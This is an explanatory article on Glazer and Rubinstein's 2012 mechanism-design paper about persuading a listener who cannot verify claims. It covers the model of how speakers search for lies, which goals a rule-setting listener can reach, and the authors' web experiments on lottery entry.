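# Glazer and Rubinstein's "A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents" (2012)

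## What situation does the paper model, and how does its speaker look for a lie?

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, models persuasion between two people, one of whom cannot check what the other says. The paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules to set for people who have private information and interests of their own. Work in this field usually assumes that everyone finds their best move, however hard it is to find. Glazer and Rubinstein instead assume that agents are boundedly rational, which here means that they find it hard to invent a good lie and use a simple procedure to look for one. The person who sets the rules knows this procedure and can exploit it.

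The paper opens with a true story from a bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told a customer, M.R., that the bar was full, and M.R. asked what time people had to arrive by to get in. The hostess said by 12, and added that once the bar is full, only people with a friend already inside can enter. So M.R. claimed to have a friend inside. M.R. remarked that without the hostess's answer, there would have been no way to know which lie to tell.

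The hostess could not check the claim, so announcing her condition told customers what to say to get in. A cleverer condition would not have stopped a fully rational customer, who would work out a story that met it and tell that story whether or not it was true. If all customers were fully rational, any condition that let some of them in would let them all in. The hostess can only benefit from the fact that real customers are not so good at making up stories, and Glazer and Rubinstein study how much this can help her.

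Glazer and Rubinstein use a bar as their example, but they have in mind people such as a patient who wants a particular treatment from a doctor, a parent who wants to move a child to another school, or a crime suspect who wants to go free. In each case, one person asks questions whose answers are hard to verify, and the other has little time and no expert advice.

### The listener's rules

The model has a speaker, who makes a request, and a listener, who accepts or rejects it. The relevant information about the speaker is a list of K true-or-false facts, where K is at least 2. A profile marks each fact as true (1) or false (0), so with three facts, 101 means that the first and third are true and the second is false. Only the speaker knows the true profile. The speaker wants the listener to accept the request whatever the true profile is. The listener wants to accept it only if the true profile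 is in A, the set of deserving profiles, and to reject it if the profile is in R, the set of all the others.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that all 2^K profiles are possible. This excludes lists in which one fact determines another, such as a list with both "is female" and "is male". If some profiles were impossible, the model would have to specify whether the speaker knows which ones. A speaker who did not know might declare an impossible profile and reveal the lie, which would make the listener's task easier.

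The listener moves first and announces a codex, Λ, a set of rules that the declared profile must satisfy. The speaker then declares a profile, which may be true or false. The listener has committed to applying the codex to that declaration, even if they suspect a lie.

Each rule has an "if" part, the antecedent, and a "then" part, the consequent. The antecedent fixes one or more of the facts, and the consequent fixes exactly one other fact. An example is "If v4 is true and v1 is false, then v3 is true." A profile violates a rule only if it meets the antecedent and fails the consequent, so a profile that fails the antecedent satisfies the rule.

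Some rules that don't fit this format can be rewritten so that they do. A rule with two demands in its consequent splits into two rules, and "v1 or v2 must be true" becomes the pair "if not v1, then v2" and "if not v2, then v1". But the format excludes demands with no antecedent, such as "v1 and v2 must both be true". A rule like that would reveal the right answers about v1 and v2 to every speaker, deserving or not. The hostess had this problem because "you must have a friend inside" has no "if" part that depends on the customer, so it gave everyone the same useful hint.

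Glazer and Rubinstein also require the codex to be coherent. Two rules may not demand opposite answers about the same characteristic if one person could meet both antecedents. For example, a codex cannot contain both "if v1, then v3" and "if v2, then not v3", because a speaker for whom v1 and v2 are both true would have to both have and lack the third characteristic, and would rightly complain. Glazer and Rubinstein concede that the listener could achieve more without this requirement, but they keep it because they find incoherent codexes unintuitive and unrealistic.

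### The search for a lie

Faced with a codex, the speaker proceeds as follows.

1. Check whether the true profile satisfies every rule. If it does, declare it.
2. If it does not, pick a rule that the true profile violates and change the one answer that appears in that rule's consequent. If the altered profile satisfies the whole codex, declare it. If not, drop it, go back to the true profile and try another violated rule.
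3. When there are no more violated rules to try, give up and declare the truth, which the listener will reject.

Because the search returns to the truth in step 2, the speaker cannot find a lie that takes two successive corrections. If an altered profile breaks another rule, the speaker starts again from the honest answers instead of correcting the altered ones.

The speaker's search starts from the truth because Glazer and Rubinstein think it reasonable that people in a hurry start from what they know. The listener could also learn nothing from a speaker whose behaviour did not depend on the true profile. Glazer and Rubinstein (2011), in *A Model of Persuasion with a Boundedly Rational Agent*, an earlier version of the paper, put the limitation more starkly, saying that the speaker cannot conceive of any profiles except the true one and those to which the codex leads from it. They compared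 finding a perfect lie to solving a system of equations. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, describe the truth as the anchor of the speaker's lies and point out that a listener who knows how speakers move away from the truth can reason backwards from the declared profile to the true profiles that could have produced it.

Glazer and Rubinstein admit that their assumptions are "to some extent arbitrary", but they think their experiments support the main features of the procedure.

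The formal definition replaces the three steps with a relation between profiles, the guidance relation. Take a true profile s and another profile s′. The codex guides the speaker from s to s′ if, for every fact v on which the two differ, it contains a rule that meets these conditions:

- the consequent of the rule is about v, and s′ satisfies it;
- both s and s′ satisfy the antecedent of the rule.

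So a violated rule must justify each changed answer, and the facts in that rule's antecedent must stay the same. Every profile also counts as guiding to itself, since no answer changes.

This definition allows the speaker to change more than one answer. The paper's example has four facts and three rules: if v1, then not v3; if v2, then not v4; and if v2, v3 and v4, then not v1. A speaker whose true profile is 1111 violates all three. Changing a single answer gives 1101, 1110 or 0111. The codex also guides the speaker to 1100, which changes both v3 and v4, because the change to v3 relies only on v1, the change to v4 relies only on v2, and v1 and v2 both stay true. It does not guide the speaker to 0101, which changes v1 and v3, because the rule that justifies changing v3 requires v1 to stay true.

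In this example, each of the three single changes leaves some rule broken, and only 1100 satisfies the codex. A speaker who followed the three steps exactly would give up, while the speaker in the formal definition succeeds. Glazer and Rubinstein describe the steps as what they "essentially" assume. This looseness doesn't undermine their results, because a listener never needs a codex that calls for two changes at once.

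A codex Λ determines two sets of profiles. T(Λ) contains the profiles that satisfy every rule, which the listener will accept if the speaker declares them. P(Λ) contains the true profiles from which the speaker can succeed, either by being honest or because the codex guides the speaker to some profile in T(Λ). Only one violated rule has to lead the speaker to such a profile, even if the others don't. Every profile in T(Λ) is also in P(Λ), but P(Λ) can be larger, and the listener cares about P(Λ).

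A set A of profiles is implementable if P(Λ) = A for some codex Λ, so that every deserving speaker persuades the listener and no undeserving speaker does. A is truthfully implementable if T(Λ) = P(Λ) = A for some codex Λ, so that every deserving speaker can also persuade the listener by telling the truth.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's analogy, agents live all over the globe, and you want to reward only those in certain places but cannot observe where anyone is. You know that they all use the same program to solve equations and that they tend to enter their own coordinates as its starting point. You could then look for a system of equations that the program solves in time only from the right starting points, and reward whoever comes back with a solution. The system of equations represents the codex, and the starting point represents the agent's true profile.

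### A hiring test

The paper's main illustration is a search committee that wants to hire people with consistent preferences. It describes three plans of action, a, b and c, and asks each candidate to compare them in pairs. Consistency here means transitivity: someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Let v1 stand for "a over b", v2 for "b over c" and v3 for "c over a". Of the eight profiles, six are ordinary rankings. The other two, 111 and 000, go round in a circle. The committee wants the six and not the two, and it has to announce its conditions in advance. It announces four:

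- R1: a candidate who puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c (if v1 and v2, then not v3).
- R2: a candidate who puts c above b and b above a must also put c above a (if not v1 and not v2, then v3).
- R3: a candidate who puts a above both of the others must put c above b (if v1 and not v3, then not v2).
- R4: a candidate who puts c above both of the others must put a above b (if v3 and not v2, then v1).

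Alice ranks a first, c second and b last, which is 100. She violates nothing and passes by telling the truth.

Bob ranks them a, b, c, so his profile is 110. This satisfies the antecedent of R3 but not its consequent, so the committee would reject his honest answers. Guided by R3, he keeps his answers about a and b and about a and c, but reverses the one about b and c. He then declares 100, which is Alice's profile, and passes.

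Carol prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so her profile is 111. The only rule she violates is R1, so the only lie she tries is to reverse her third answer, which gives 110. This is Bob's true profile, and it violates R3. If she then made the same correction Bob made, she would reach 100 and get a job. She doesn't, because after a failed attempt she goes back to her true preferences, which violate no other rule.

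The remaining profiles follow the same patterns.

| True profile | Preferences | Violates | Lie to try | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Alice) | a, then c, then b | nothing | none needed | passes honestly |
| 101 | c, then a, then b | nothing | none needed | passes honestly |
| 011 | b, then c, then a | nothing | none needed | passes honestly |
| 010 | b, then a, then c | nothing | none needed | passes honestly |
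| 110 (Bob) | a, then b, then c | R3 | 100 | passes by lying |
| 001 | c, then b, then a | R4 | 101 | passes by lying |
| 111 (Carol) | a over b, b over c, c over a | R1 | 110 | fails |
| 000 | b over a, c over b, a over c | R2 | 001 | fails |

T(Λ) is {100, 101, 011, 010}, the four rankings in which b is not in the middle. P(Λ) contains these four plus 110 and 001. It excludes only the two circular profiles, 000 and 111, so the codex implements the committee's goal.

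R3 and R4 have nothing to do with consistency, and they reject people whose preferences are consistent. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, explains their purpose by retelling the story in two stages, with the director of an MBA programme in place of the committee. At first the director announces only R1 and R2, which seems natural because the profiles that satisfy them are exactly the six transitive ones. But then everyone gets in. Carol, who violates R1, reverses her third answer and declares 110, which violates neither rule. The candidate with profile 000 gets in the same way by declaring 001. R3 and R4 block these two lies. They also block honest candidates whose profiles are 110 and 001, but those candidates already have the profiles that the others lie to reach, and the rule that blocks each of them points to a lie that works.

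Under these conditions, two of the six deserving types must lie to get what they deserve. The director does not mind, and according to Rubinstein, any other set of conditions that separated good candidates from bad would also require some white lies.

This should surprise an economist because of a standard result called the revelation principle. It holds that if one set of rules can produce an outcome, another set can produce the same outcome with everyone honestly reporting what they know. In the usual proof, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches, the designer asks for the truth and then treats each report as the message that someone with that information would have sent under the old rules.

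In Glazer and Rubinstein's model the principle fails. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, had already worked out when the principle remains valid if the messages open to a person depend on the truth. In the hiring test, a committee following the proof would treat an honest 110 as if it were 100 and accept it, and would do the same for 001, so that Bob no longer had to lie. But this is the same as using R1 and R2 alone, a test Carol can pass. The proof assumes that if Carol could gain by posing as Bob under the new rules, she could already have gained by copying his message, 100, under the old ones, but she never found that message under the old rules.

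## Which goals can the listener reach, and when must deserving speakers lie?

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any set A, the listener can find a codex that accepts exactly the profiles in A when speakers declare them. This result is of limited use, because undeserving speakers can also learn from the codex how to lie. Two codexes that accept the same declarations can differ greatly in how much they help liars.

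Take a principal who wants people with a consistent attitude to three scenarios. Each person answers "positive" (1) or "negative" (0) about each scenario, and the principal wants those who give the same answer three times, so A = {111, 000}. Each of these codexes accepts 111 and 000 and nothing else:

| Codex | Who succeeds |
|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first. | everyone |
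| The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second. | everyone except 100 and 011 |
| The scenarios stand in a circle. If the answers to two consecutive scenarios differ, the answer to the next one must match the later of the two. | only 111 and 000 |

The first codex is useless, because any speaker can keep the first answer and copy it to the other two. A speaker whose true profile is 100 declares 111. This changes two answers at once, but both changes rely only on the first answer, which stays the same.

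Under the second codex, the same person gets stuck. Their second answer doesn't match their first, so they change it and get 110, but then the third answer doesn't match the second. Those two answers matched in the true profile, so no violated rule required changing the third. A speaker whose true profile is 011 gets stuck at 001 in the same way.

The circular codex consists of six rules, one of which is "if v1 and not v3, then v2". A speaker whose true profile is 100 violates this rule and no other, and so tries 110. But 110 violates "if v2 and not v3, then not v1", which points to 010. The remaining rules continue the chain:

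100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001 → 101 → 100

Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". Each undeserving speaker takes only one step around the circle, to the true profile of another undeserving speaker, finds that the codex rejects that profile too, and gives up. Speakers with 111 or 000 violate no rules and can tell the truth, so this codex truthfully implements A.

### Rules as arrows

Two profiles are neighbours if they differ in exactly one answer. With three facts, you can picture the eight profiles as the corners of a cube, with an edge between each pair of neighbours.

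Every rule in the circular codex mentions all three facts. Only one profile violates each rule, and the rule guides a speaker with that profile to only one neighbour, so you can draw the rule as an arrow along an edge of the cube, from that profile to the neighbour. The codex accepts a profile if no arrow leaves it. A speaker succeeds if their true profile is accepted, or if an arrow leads from it to an accepted profile. Coherence means that two neighbours can't have arrows pointing at each other, since the two rules would have the same antecedent and require opposite answers.

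A codex is canonical if every rule mentions all K facts, at most one arrow leaves each profile, and the codex rejects a deserving profile only if it guides some undeserving speaker there. Conradie and colleagues call a codex that meets the first two conditions "quasi-canonical". Glazer and Rubinstein prove that if any codex implements a goal, a canonical one does too, and that the same is true of truthful implementation. So to find out whether the listener can reach a goal, it is enough to check whether the arrows that goal requires can exist.

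### When every deserving speaker can be honest

Two undeserving profiles belong to the same connected component of R if you can get from one to the other in steps between neighbours without passing through a deserving profile. A cycle is a closed loop of such steps through at least four different profiles. According to Proposition 2, the listener can truthfully implement A if and only if every connected component of R contains a cycle.

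To see why the cycles are necessary, suppose a codex truthfully implements A. Every undeserving profile must violate some rule, or the speaker could succeed by telling the truth. Correcting the answer in that rule's consequent leads to a neighbour. The codex must reject this neighbour too, or the speaker could succeed by lying. Since the codex accepts every deserving profile, the neighbour must be undeserving.

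The same argument applies to the neighbour and to each profile after it, so you can keep moving from one undeserving profile to another. There are finitely many of them, so you eventually return to one you have already visited, which closes a loop. Coherence rules out opposite arrows, so you can't step straight back to the profile you just left, and the loop must have more than two profiles. Every answer that changes along the loop has to change back, so the number of steps is even and the loop has at least four profiles, all in the component where you started.

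To see why the cycles are enough, build the codex:

1. In each component, choose a cycle and draw arrows round it in one direction.
2. From every other profile in the component, draw an arrow to the next profile on a shortest path to the cycle.
3. Write the rule that corresponds to each arrow.

No two arrows point at each other, because the arrows on the cycle all run in the same direction and the others all lead closer to the cycle. Each undeserving profile has one outgoing arrow, which leads to another undeserving profile, and the codex rejects that profile too. No arrow leaves a deserving profile, so every deserving speaker succeeds by telling the truth.

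### When some deserving speakers have to lie

In the hiring test, the undeserving profiles are 111 and 000, the two circular preferences. All the neighbours of each are deserving, so each forms its own connected component, and a single profile can't contain a cycle. This proves Rubinstein's remark that some good candidates must lie under any conditions that separate the good from the bad. In the unanimity example, the listener wants to accept only 111 and 000, and the six undeserving profiles form a single cycle. A committee that wanted only people with circular preferences could therefore let all of them be honest.

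The committee can still reach its goal if it accepts some lying. According to Proposition 7, A is implementable if and only if every connected component of R contains either a cycle or a profile r with a deserving neighbour s that itself has a deserving neighbour t.

The profile s is a decoy. The codex guides the undeserving speaker from r to s but rejects s, so the lie fails. A speaker whose true profile is s can't succeed by being honest, but the codex guides this speaker to t, which it accepts. The speaker who started from r never reaches t because that would take two corrections in a row. In the hiring test, r is Carol's profile (111), s is Bob's (110) and t is Alice's (100). On the other side of the cube, r, s and t are 000, 001 and 101. If the component contains other undeserving profiles, the codex guides speakers with those profiles towards r, so they also end up claiming profiles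 that it rejects.

The condition is necessary for much the same reason as in the truthful case. Take a canonical codex that implements A. If every arrow that starts in a component also ends there, the arrows must form a cycle. Otherwise some arrow leads from an undeserving r to a deserving s. The codex must reject s, or the speaker at r would succeed. But the speaker at s deserves to succeed, so an arrow must lead from s to a profile t that the codex accepts, and t must be deserving too.

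Proving that the condition is sufficient is harder, because the codex may have to reject a profile for one component and accept it for another. Glazer and Rubinstein handle the components one at a time and redirect earlier arrows that cause conflicts.

The decoys also determine how many deserving types must lie in the hiring test. The profile 111 needs a decoy among 110, 101 and 011, and 000 needs one among 100, 010 and 001. No profile is on both lists, so at least two deserving types must lie under any codex that works. Under the committee's four rules, exactly two do.

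### A goal that no codex can reach

Suppose a principal wants to find decisive people. The principal describes a dilemma with three possible solutions, asks whether each is appropriate, and wants to accept people who think exactly one is. So A = {100, 010, 001}.

The problem is the speaker with profile 000, who finds none of the solutions appropriate. The codex must reject 000, so some rule guides this speaker to a profile with one true fact, say 001. The codex must then reject 001 as well, so the deserving speaker with that profile needs a lie that works. But the neighbours of 001 are 000, 101 and 011, all undeserving, so none of them can serve as t.

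This speaker could change two answers at once and declare 010 only if the codex contained the rule "if not v1, then v2", because only the first answer stays the same. That rule would also guide the speaker at 000 to 010, so if the codex accepted 010, both speakers would succeed. The same argument rules out 100, so no codex implements A.

The principal can't accept only these three decisive types, but can implement the opposite goal of accepting everyone else. Three rules are enough: if v1, then v3; if v3, then v2; if v2, then v1. Only 000 and 111 satisfy all three. A speaker with two true facts succeeds by also claiming the third, while a speaker with one true fact claims a second and fails.

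### Exaggeration

Now suppose the listener has a positive opinion on K issues and wants to know whether the speaker shares it on at least m of them, where m is between 1 and K − 1. Glazer and Rubinstein use a codex in which any profile with at most m true facts violates a rule that requires one more fact to be true. Each rule specifies which of the other facts are true and which are false, and requires the remaining fact to be true in that case.

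This codex accepts only profiles with at least m + 1 true facts, one more than the listener wants to require. The listener relies on speakers with exactly m to claim one more than they have, which gets them accepted. Speakers with fewer than m also claim one more, but their total is still too low.

If m is at least 3, the listener can let every deserving speaker be honest, because the undeserving profiles then include all those with one or two true facts, and some of these form a cycle. With four facts, one cycle is 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0010, 0011, 0001, 1001 and back to 1000. If m is 2, the only undeserving profiles are the all-false profile and its neighbours. If m is 1, the only one is the all-false profile. Neither set contains a cycle, so some deserving speakers have to exaggerate.

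### How often is lying necessary?

Propositions 3 and 8 identify broader families of goals that the listener can reach when there are at least three facts. Every deserving speaker can be honest if any of these holds:

- A contains at most K − 1 profiles.
- A consists of the profiles with at least m true facts, and m is at least 3.
- Some fact is true in every deserving profile, or false in every one.
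- Two of the facts never affect whether a profile is deserving.

The limit of K − 1 profiles is exact. Removing K − 1 profiles from the cube, or from its counterpart with more facts, leaves the rest connected, because any two profiles that aren't neighbours have K separate paths between them. But K deserving profiles can surround a single undeserving one, as happens to 000 when the principal looks for decisive people.

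The listener can also reach the goal, though perhaps only with some lying, if any of these holds:

- Some fact guarantees, whenever it is true, that the profile is deserving.
- R contains at most K profiles.
- Making more facts true never turns a deserving profile into an undeserving one. An example is a listener who accepts anyone with both v1 and v2, or with v3, v4 and v5.

Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that truthful implementation is easy when the listener should rarely accept, because the many undeserving profiles leave plenty of room for cycles of lies. When the listener should rarely reject, they conclude that some deserving speakers will have to lie. This is true when there are one, two or three undeserving profiles, which are too few for a cycle. But four that form a cycle are enough for truthful implementation, however many deserving profiles surround them. "Rare" here refers to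 the number of profiles, not the number of people who have them, since the model contains no probabilities.

With three facts, there are 256 possible sets A, so it is possible to count every case. A corollary in the February 2012 version of Glazer and Rubinstein's working paper describes which sets are implementable. The totals are not theirs, but they follow from the corollary.

| Goal with three facts | Number of sets |
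|---|---|
| Every deserving speaker can be honest | 68 |
| Some deserving speakers must lie | 178 |
| No codex works | 10 |

According to the corollary, no codex works if and only if A consists of three or four profiles, no two of them neighbours. There are ten such sets. Four of the eight profiles have an even number of 1s and four have an odd number. Each group gives one set of four and four sets of three, and no other sets qualify.

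Truthful implementation works for all 37 sets A with at most two profiles, including the empty set. It also works when all deserving profiles agree on some fact, so that they lie on one face of the cube. Each of the six faces adds four sets of three profiles and one set of four, for 30 more sets. The last set is "accept everyone". The corollary's wording leaves it out, but a codex with no rules implements it.

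So the listener can reach about 96% of the possible goals, but most of them require some lying. The working paper shows that with only two facts, the listener cannot reach 6 of the 16 possible goals, including all four that accept just one profile.

### Two irrelevant questions

These limits all depend on the listener being unable to add questions. By Proposition 3, a goal is truthfully implementable if two of the facts never affect whether a profile is deserving. The listener can therefore make a difficult goal truthfully implementable by adding two irrelevant questions.

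Suppose the hiring committee also asks whether candidates own a bicycle (w1) and whether they drink coffee (w2). Carol's circular preferences now correspond to four profiles, one for each pair of answers to the new questions. All four are undeserving, and they form a cycle. Four rules send her round it:

- If v1, v2, v3 and not w2, then w1.
- If v1, v2, v3 and w1, then w2.
- If v1, v2, v3 and w2, then not w1.
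- If v1, v2, v3 and not w1, then not w2.

If Carol has no bicycle and doesn't drink coffee, she violates only the rule that requires a bicycle. If she then claims to own one, she violates the rule that requires coffee. Her answers to the two new questions lead from 00 to 10, from 10 to 11, from 11 to 01 and from 01 back to 00, and the codex rejects all four combinations. Four similar rules deal with the profile 000. No candidate with consistent preferences violates any of these eight rules, so Bob can be honest too.

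Together, Carol's four rules forbid the profile 111. She could get the job by lying about her preferences, but every rule she violates leads her to change her answer about bicycles or coffee instead. This works only if she corrects the consequent and leaves the antecedent alone.

The same method works for any goal. For each undeserving profile of answers to the original questions, the listener writes four rules that keep the speaker cycling through the irrelevant answers. Even the search for decisive people becomes possible, using 20 rules for its five undeserving profiles. So the impossibility results, and the need for deserving speakers to lie, hold only when the list of questions is fixed.

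The drawback of a canonical codex is its length. Only one profile violates each rule, so the codex needs at least as many rules as there are undeserving profiles. With ten facts and nine deserving profiles, it needs at least 1,015 rules. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a canonical codex keeps the speaker's task relatively simple, because it suggests at most one lie. But the speaker still has to find the one rule that their true profile violates, which is hard to do quickly.

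Some goals need far fewer rules if the codex doesn't have to be canonical. The hostess at the bar wanted only customers with a friend inside. She could have replaced "v1, v2, v3" in Carol's four rules with "you have no friend inside". Those four rules would have been enough no matter how many other facts a customer's profile contained. With ten facts in all, a canonical codex for the same goal would need 512 rules.

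## Do people lie the way the model says, and what if they search differently?

All these results depend on speakers who change the consequent of a rule they break and return to the truth if that fails. Glazer and Rubinstein ran three web experiments to see whether real people do anything like this. The subjects came from more than 30 countries, and all had taken a course in game theory.

### The cake experiments

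Subjects first answered three questions about themselves: whether they usually go to bed before or after midnight, prefer cheesecake or chocolate cake, and have a birthday on an odd or even day of the month. They had not yet seen any rules, so they had no reason to lie. On the next screen they learned that they could enter a lottery for $100 if their answers to the same three questions broke none of six rules. One rule required people who go to bed before midnight and prefer chocolate cake to have a birthday on an even day. Subjects were to assume that they very much wanted to take part and that the organisers could not check their answers.

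Write 1 for "before midnight", "cheesecake" and "odd day", in that order. All three codexes accept only 110 and 011. A subject with any other true profile has one lie to try:

| True profile | First cake codex | Second cake codex | Third cake codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 011 (accepted) | 011 (accepted) | 101 |
| 010 | 011 (accepted) | 110 (accepted) | 000 |
| 100 | 110 (accepted) | 110 (accepted) | 000 |
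| 001 | 101 | 011 (accepted) | 101 |
| 101 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 000 | 001 | 001 | 001 |

Under the model, subjects with profile 110 or 011 should tell the truth and pass, and those whose suggested lie is accepted should tell that lie and pass. The rest, who are the undeserving subjects, should all tell the truth and fail.

| Codex | Group | Subjects | Predicted success | Actual success | Declared the truth |
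|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | honest pass | 104 | 100% | 80% | 71% |
| First | guided lie | 180 | 100% | 54% | 29% |
| First | undeserving | 261 | 0% | 36% | 34% |
| Second | honest pass | 52 | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Second | guided lie | 123 | 100% | 63% | 27% |
| Second | undeserving | 65 | 0% | 45% | 15% |
| Third | honest pass | 26 | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| Third | undeserving | 100 | 0% | 34% | 44% |

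### How well does the model do?

Success clearly depends on the truth, as Glazer and Rubinstein emphasise. But the first group's high success rate is weak evidence for their procedure, since any theory in which some people are honest predicts it. Comparing the other two groups is a better test, because everyone in them has to lie to succeed. Under both codexes where some subjects had a guided lie, those subjects succeeded 18 percentage points more often than the undeserving. The gap is larger among subjects who didn't declare the truth. About 76% of those with a guided lie succeeded under the first codex and 86% under the second, compared with 55% and 53% of the undeserving.

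The model predicts that no undeserving subject gets in, but between 34% and 45% did. Picking one of the eight profiles blindly would succeed 25% of the time. Even that comparison understates the model's error, because many undeserving subjects never lied. Under each codex, more than half of those who did lie found an accepted profile, while a false profile chosen at random would have been accepted two times in seven. Quite a few of these subjects seem to have worked out which profile would be accepted.

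The response times fit this. Under the first codex, the median successful subject took 125 seconds in the honest group, 157 seconds in the guided group and 317 seconds in the undeserving group. Glazer and Rubinstein take this as evidence that undeserving speakers find the task harder. In their February 2012 working paper, they warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions from response times, but the warning is missing from the published version. The times also cover only people who succeeded, so they don't measure how long the others tried. The undeserving group's median of over five minutes is also long for a model about people in a hurry. In Rubinstein's later retelling of the hiring test, the director sets a short time limit. The published description of the experiments mentions none, so a deadline might have stopped more undeserving subjects from succeeding.

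Failed attempts fit the model better. Under the first codex, 251 subjects who needed a lie failed to find one that worked. Of these, 56% declared the truth, as the procedure prescribes. Another 35% declared 100, 101 or 001, the rejected profiles that some rule leads to, and only 9% declared one of the three profiles that no rule leads to.

### Did the rules choose the lie?

The most direct test of guidance is which lie people told. Under the first codex, 97 subjects in the guided group succeeded, and 68% of them chose the profile the codex guided them to. Choosing at random between the two accepted profiles would give 50%.

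This average combines very different rates for different true profiles. Of the 72 successful subjects with true profiles 111 or 010, 54 chose 011, as the model predicts. Of the 25 with true profile 100, the published percentages imply that only about 12 chose 110. The other 13 or so chose 011, which reverses all three of their true answers. It is hard to see these people as starting from the truth and correcting one rule.

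Glazer and Rubinstein ran the second codex to address the possibility that 011 was popular for a reason other than guidance. In the first codex, two rules lead to 011 and only one leads to 110, so a subject looking for a profile that fits the rules might notice 011 first. The second codex has two rules leading to each accepted profile, and 51 of the 78 successful subjects in the guided group (65%) still chose the one to which it guided them.

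This helps, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. Under the second codex, subjects with 100 or 001 can reach the guided profile by changing one answer but must change all three to reach the other accepted profile. They might choose the guided profile because it is closer to the truth, without following the rules' directions. Subjects with 111 or 010 are one change away from both accepted profiles, so their choices would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report those choices separately.

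Glazer and Rubinstein argue against a model in which people consider only the truth and its neighbours, using two results from the first codex. One is the 54 out of 72, since both accepted profiles were neighbours of these subjects' true profiles. The other concerns undeserving subjects with 001, who had an accepted neighbour (011) that the codex did not guide them to. Their success rate was 37%, the same as for 101 and close to the 33% for 000, although neither of those profiles has an accepted neighbour. If people checked all the neighbours of the truth, the subjects with 001 should have done much better. The second result is stronger evidence because the popularity of 011 can't explain it, since a popular 011 would have helped these subjects too.

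The model also leaves out reluctance to lie. More than a quarter of the subjects with a guided lie declared the truth and were out of the lottery. Some may not have found the lie, but others may not have wanted to tell it. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues of experiments in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. The best lie in these experiments is obvious, yet participants collected only about 25% of what they could have gained by lying. Such honesty helps a listener whose codex lets every deserving speaker tell the truth, but it hurts one who relies on white lies, because deserving speakers like Bob are rejected if they won't lie.

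The results are roughly consistent with this. With the honest and guided groups combined, the first codex admitted about 63% of deserving subjects and 36% of undeserving ones, and the second about 71% and 45%. The third, which truthfully implements its goal, admitted 81% and 34%. It best distinguished deserving from undeserving subjects, but it had only 26 deserving subjects.

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared, and Rubinstein's later survey still relies on them.

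### Two misprints

The published description of the experiments contains two slips. One is in the fifth rule of the first codex, which, as printed, requires people who prefer cheesecake and have an even birthday to go to bed after midnight. It should say "odd" to match the formal version of the rule. The printed rule would make the codex reject 110 and accept 111. The slip is already in the February 2012 working paper, where Alice, who passes, and Bob, who breaks the fifth rule, have the same profile.

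The other slip is in the third codex, where the listed guidance sends 100 to 101 and 101 back to 100. Coherence forbids this, as Conradie and colleagues also prove for codexes whose rules mention every fact. Sending 100 to 000 instead, as in the table above, repairs the list. No other change to a single arrow repairs it and still keeps every undeserving speaker out.

It is unclear from the paper whether subjects saw the wrong rules or the authors made the mistakes when writing up the results. If subjects saw the printed fifth rule, the groups and success rates for the first codex are wrong. The second mistake matters less, since undeserving speakers are stuck under either version.

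### Speakers who keep going

A speaker whose first lie fails might treat the false profile as if it were true and correct that, instead of starting again from the true one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this iterative guidance.

Carol now passes the hiring test because she goes on from 110 to 100, which the committee accepts. The other circular candidate goes from 000 to 001 to 101 and passes too, so everyone passes.

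No other set of rules would help the committee. Proposition 4 states that if speakers keep following guidance, the listener can achieve a goal if and only if it is truthfully implementable. A codex that achieves the goal with such speakers must reject every undeserving profile, so each of these profiles breaks a rule that leads to some neighbour. That neighbour must also be undeserving, because a chain of corrections leads from every deserving profile to an accepted one, and the undeserving speaker could follow it. A codex that keeps only one arrow from each undeserving profile to such a neighbour therefore accepts every deserving profile and never leads an undeserving speaker to an accepted one.

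The circle of lies still works if speakers search through several steps, because each step only leads to another profile in the circle. In a May 2012 draft, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that extra steps don't help undeserving speakers under any codex that truthfully implements its goal. Any chain from an undeserving profile to an accepted one would have to include a step directly from an undeserving profile to a deserving one. The codex accepts all deserving profiles, so a speaker whose true profile was the one just before that step could have succeeded with a single lie, which truthful implementation rules out.

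A listener with such a codex doesn't need to know how persistent speakers are. But decoys work only if speakers stop after one correction. With three facts, the listener can reach 246 of the 256 goals if speakers stop there, but only 68 if they persist.

Persistence doesn't seem to explain why so many undeserving subjects won a place in the cake lottery. Under the first codex, they could all have reached 110 by continuing to make corrections, two from 101, three from 001 and four from 000. Under the third codex, they would have cycled forever. But their success rates were almost the same, 36% under the first codex and 34% under the third.

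A speaker caught in a circle can also escape by noticing it and starting again elsewhere. In *Magical Implementation*, a later paper about disputes between two people, Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) assume instead that a speaker who gets stuck picks a new starting point at random and continues, and so always finds an acceptable answer if there is one. They conclude that a listener facing only one such speaker could not succeed, except in the trivial cases where the speaker always or never deserves to win.

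### Speakers who change the "if" part

You can stop breaking an if-then rule by satisfying the consequent, as the model assumes, or by no longer meeting the antecedent. Glazer and Rubinstein mention the second way but don't explore it.

The committee's rules would work much less well if people searched differently. Carol, for example, breaks the rule "if v1 and v2, then not v3". If she reverses her first or second answer instead of her third, she gets 011 or 101, and the committee accepts both. The irrelevant questions about bicycles and coffee don't help either, because the rules that use them make it fairly obvious which preferences are the problem. She can reverse any one of these and pass.

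Rewording the rules can't fix this if speakers are willing to change any answer that appears in a rule they break. Suppose an undeserving profile differs from an accepted one in a single answer. The undeserving profile breaks some rule that the accepted one satisfies, so the differing answer must appear in that rule. A speaker who tries changing each answer in the rule in turn will find the accepted profile.

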